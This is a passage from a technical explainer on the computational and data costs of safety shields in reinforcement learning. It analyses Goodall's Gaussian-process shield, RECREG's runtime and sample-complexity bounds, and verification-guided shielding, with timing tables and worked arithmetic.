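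J(new policy) ≥ J(old policy) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

ζ is the loss that the engineers will tolerate, and δ is the probability that the recorded data misleads the learning program. "Safe" refers only to the return, so a policy can satisfy this guarantee and still be dangerous.

A shield can make such a guarantee impossible to meet. Suppose the old policy sent the delivery robot across the pond in a cold winter, when the ice always held, and earned 10 points per trip. If the shield now permits only the road, which earns 5 points per trip, no shielded policy can come within ζ = 1 of the old return. The comparison makes sense only if the old policy also obeys the shield, or if ζ is large enough to cover the return lost to the safety rule.

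If the old policy took the road, the guarantee can hold, and the new policy will very probably earn at least 4 points. It may still never use the canal path. The record contains no trips along that path, so neither the shield nor the learning program has any data about it.

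## What the guarantee costs in computation and data

A shield has to run its check at every step during operation, because the current state and the proposed action are not known earlier. This applies even to a policy that is almost always safe. In Goodall's method, these checks take up most of the training time when the shield is active throughout training.

The computation needed to simulate one path grows in proportion to the recovery horizon N, and for K random simulations it grows with N × K. Goodall's shield uses moment matching instead of random simulations, which removes the factor K, but each predicted step then requires a calculation over all the data in the model.

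### Seconds per decision

Goodall timed both approaches on the cart-pole, using a model built from 1,000 recorded steps. The times are in seconds:

| Recovery horizon N | Moment matching | 5 samples | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.66 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 1.65 | 1.86 | 3.16 | 35.6 |
| 40 | 2.79 | 3.63 | 6.16 | 47.0 |
| 100 | 6.50 | 8.86 | 15.2 | 115.8 |

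Moment matching takes about 0.45 seconds plus 0.06 seconds for each step of the horizon N. The time for 5,000 samples also grows linearly with N, except at N = 20, where the measured time is 35.6 seconds and the linear trend gives 24. That measurement is probably an outlier, so moment matching is likely about 15 times as fast as sampling at N = 20, rather than 22 times.

At N = 20, going from 5 samples to 1,000 increases the time by only 70%, probably because the hardware runs many simulations in parallel. Beyond 1,000 samples, the time rises steeply. Even 5,000 samples can't guarantee a per-step risk below about 0.1%. A risk of 0.01% requires 46,000 samples, which would take nearly four minutes per decision if the time kept growing in proportion. With moment matching, a stricter risk limit only makes the ellipsoids larger and takes no extra time.

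If a designer can accept a risk of 0.5% per step, the choice between sampling and moment matching is closer. Sampling then needs only about 1,000 samples and takes twice as long as moment matching, but it does not require the recoveries to be nearly Gaussian.

Goodall's printed algorithm always predicts all N steps, but under the theorem, a successful check could stop at the first ellipsoid inside the invariant set. If that ellipsoid came at step 8 of 20, stopping there would cut the time from 1.65 seconds to about 0.9. A shorter horizon would also save time but could make the shield more restrictive.

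### Can a falling pole wait?

A cart-pole controller usually acts every 0.02 seconds, so a check of 1.65 seconds would last more than 80 control periods. With Goodall's constants, a motionless pole leaning by 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees) would pass the 12-degree limit in about 1.5 seconds if the cart applied no force.

However, Goodall describes the timings as runtimes for action selection without stating how many calls they average over or whether they include compilation. The software uses JAX, which can compile a calculation into machine code the first time it runs and reuse the result in later calls. Compilation may take seconds, and it can take longer for a longer horizon, so the steady growth with N does not show whether the timings include it.

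The length of the training runs suggests that repeated checks took less than 6.5 seconds each. Goodall reports several hours to a day per run. In the Hopper test, which used N = 100 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a 6.5-second check at every step would take 1.8 hours per episode. A day would then allow only 13 episodes, even ignoring the extra time needed for Hopper's seven additional state variables. The table is therefore useful for comparing the two approaches, but it does not show that the shield is 80 times too slow for a real cart.

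If the checks really were that slow, the cart could still be safe, because the program can treat an unfinished check as failed. But then every check would fail and the learned policy would never act.

Known dynamics make the problem much easier, as the 1.31-millisecond check in the hallway simulation by Kim and colleagues shows.

### Why Gaussian processes slow down as they learn

A Gaussian process makes predictions using the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for each recorded step. Computing this inverse takes time proportional to D³ for D recorded steps, so going from 1,000 steps to 5,000 multiplies the computing time by 125. Goodall's default of 1,000 steps covers only five full cart-pole runs.

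The program can reuse the inverse until it refits the model, but moment matching requires more computation at every predicted step. For each pair of state variables, including each variable paired with itself, the program fills a D × D matrix. The cart-pole's four variables need 10 matrices, Hopper's 11 need 66, and a system with 20 variables needs 210. Goodall warns that the calculations can become demanding above about 20 variables, and suggests deep kernel learning, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, as a possible remedy. A system with more variables usually needs more data to cover its states, which makes each matrix larger.

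Sparse approximations reduce this work by summarising the data with a smaller number, M, of artificial inputs called inducing points. The program chooses their positions together with the length-scales and the noise level. The main calculation takes time proportional to D × M² instead of D³. With D = 5,000 recorded steps and M = 500 inducing points, this cuts the time by a factor of 100.

Goodall implemented two sparse methods. Sparse Gaussian process regression uses the inducing points to build a simpler approximation of the large matrix. The variational version also learns a separate probability distribution over the function's values at those points. Goodall found the first method more effective.

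With that method and 5,000 recorded steps, a check at N = 20 took 2.38 seconds, only 44% longer than with the exact model and 1,000 steps. It should have been faster, because predictions can use the 500 inducing points alone. The software may repeat some calculations on the full data, or fixed overheads may take up much of the time. Sampling was much slower with the sparse model, taking 55 seconds for five samples and 166 seconds for 5,000.

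The sparse approximation also weakens the theoretical support for the guarantee, because the error bound that Goodall quotes to justify calibration applies to the exact Gaussian process. Engineers who use a sparse one need separate evidence that its uncertainty estimates still cover its errors.

### How fast RECREG runs

RECREG's exact and model-free modes need only a stored value at each decision, so they run about as fast as ordinary Q-learning. The model-based mode calculates the risk during operation. Goodall and Belardinelli report these approximate speeds, in steps per second:

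| Task | Exact and model-free modes | Model-based, exact calculation | Model-based, 10,000 simulated futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 2,600 | 1,300 | 90 |
| Bridge crossing | 2,200 | 1,000 | 80 |
| Colour bomb 2, rule 3 | 2,000 | 525 | 60 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 2,600 | 250 | 27 |

In Mini Pac-Man, the exact calculation adds about 3.6 milliseconds to each step and the simulations add about 37. The exact calculation also has no sampling error, so simulation has no advantage in tasks of this size. Simulation may have an advantage in larger tasks, because the exact calculation has to cover every state while a simulation follows only the states it reaches. From media streaming (20 states) to Mini Pac-Man (8,124 states and a longer horizon), the added time grew ninefold for the exact calculation and less than fourfold for simulation.

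But 10,000 futures are far fewer than the proof requires. For the listed error margin of 0.0005 and failure probability of 0.0001, the paper's formula gives about 79 million futures per check. At the speed measured in Mini Pac-Man, each decision would take almost five minutes.

The deep version trains at roughly half the speed of unmodified DreamerV3, and a Seaquest run takes between 8 hours and a day. The checks cause only part of this slowdown, since RECREG also has to train a second policy. The relative slowdown is smaller than in Mini Pac-Man because DreamerV3 already spends a lot of time training its neural networks.

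### Four billion visits to each action

The model-based mode also needs data before its guarantee applies. Its risk estimate covers H steps, and an error in the transition probabilities can add to the estimate's error at each of them. To keep the total error below ε′, the program has to know every transition distribution to within ε′/H. Statistical errors shrink only with the square root of the number of observations, so the number of visits has to grow with (H/ε′)². Theorem 2 in Goodall and Belardinelli requires the agent to try every action in every state at least

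C × (H/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ)

times. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the permitted probability that the data mislead the program, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify.

Media streaming has 20 states, 2 actions and a horizon of 5. For an error of 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives

(5/0.001)² × 20 × log(4,000) ≈ 4.1 billion

visits to each of the 40 state-action pairs, multiplied by C. A lemma in the proof contains an explicit inequality, which gives 1.1 billion visits per pair, or 44 billion steps in total. At 1,300 steps per second, collecting them would take 13 months, even if the agent visited all the pairs equally often.

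Goodall and Belardinelli do not state how many steps they used for training. Their schedule for reducing exploration ends after 250,000 steps, or 6,250 visits per pair if spread evenly. With that many visits, the same inequality guarantees the risk estimate only to within 42 percentage points, while the shield allows a risk of 0.1% per step. The runs lasted from several minutes to several hours. Even a full day at 2,600 steps per second would provide only 5.6 million visits per pair, about 1/200 of the number needed.

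The example also understates the number of visits needed, because its error of 0.001 equals the whole per-step allowance and the theorem requires a smaller error. Halving the error would quadruple the number of visits. For Mini Pac-Man, with 8,124 states and a horizon of 20, the formula gives 49 trillion visits per pair for the same error and δ.

Most of the difficulty comes from the required accuracy. In media streaming, each transition distribution must be accurate to within 0.0002. Estimating a single coin's bias that accurately with 99% confidence takes about 66 million tosses by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error.

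Information about the task can reduce the total number of steps. Packets arrive and leave at the same rates however full the buffer is, so a program given this fact could combine the data from all 20 states and need only about a twentieth of the steps. RECREG already benefits in this way from being given the automaton. The theorem counts only the environment's states, so a rule with a 22-state automaton does not multiply the number of visits by 22.

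The model-based mode still exceeded the required safety in media streaming, but with so little data the theorem does not explain that result.

Goodall's Gaussian processes need far less data because they assume smooth dynamics, so an observation in one state also gives information about nearby states. On the cart-pole, Goodall's learned policy reached the best possible return more than ten times as fast as the two constrained methods. This comparison used the policy without its shield, and the constrained methods had no backup policy or invariant set to start from. Goodall's theorem does not specify how many steps the model needs before it is calibrated.

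### Checking only where it matters

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduce the cost by identifying in advance where a trained policy needs a shield. They trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks and selected the five best for each. On Particle World, a simple two-dimensional task, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but formal verification showed that each would act unsafely on some inputs.

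In a further test, a shield prevented all collisions but made each episode take 31 to 40 times as long. Its checks changed only 5% to 11% of the actions the policy proposed.

The new method divides the possible inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate which are safe. A verification program then tries to prove that the policy acts safely throughout each region estimated to be safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe. This can leave about 60,000 small unsafe regions. Searching through them at every step would take time, so a clustering program merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which causes unnecessary checks but does not weaken the guarantee.

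During operation, the shield runs only when the current input lies in one of the merged regions. The table gives the range over five policies for each task, with running times relative to the same policy without a shield:

| Task | Steps with the shield active | Running time, full shield | Running time, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

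Looking up the region also takes time. For one Mapless Navigation policy, the shield was active for only 1.3% of steps, yet episodes took 1.6 times as long as without a shield. Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification on this task to save time, so its results have only a probabilistic guarantee.

Verifying one Particle World policy took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a computer cluster. That is acceptable once, after training, but every training update invalidates the map of safe regions, whereas the proof for a recovery-based shield remains valid. Corsi and colleagues plan to bring their method into training.

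Applying it to a recovery-based shield would also require a harder proof. The verifier would have to show, for a whole region of states, that the backup policy can bring the system back after the learned policy's action. If the dynamics model were learned, engineers would have to repeat this proof whenever the model changed.

A map that covers every possible action would remain valid while the policy learns. In the earlier example of a car travelling at 20 m/s, suppose the engine can accelerate the car by at most 2 m/s². If the horizon is long enough and the wall is more than 54.35 m away, the car can still stop after any action the policy proposes, so the shield needs to run the simulation only when the car is closer. The map depends on the dynamics and the backup policy, and it would save the most computation in tasks where the system spends long periods far from danger.
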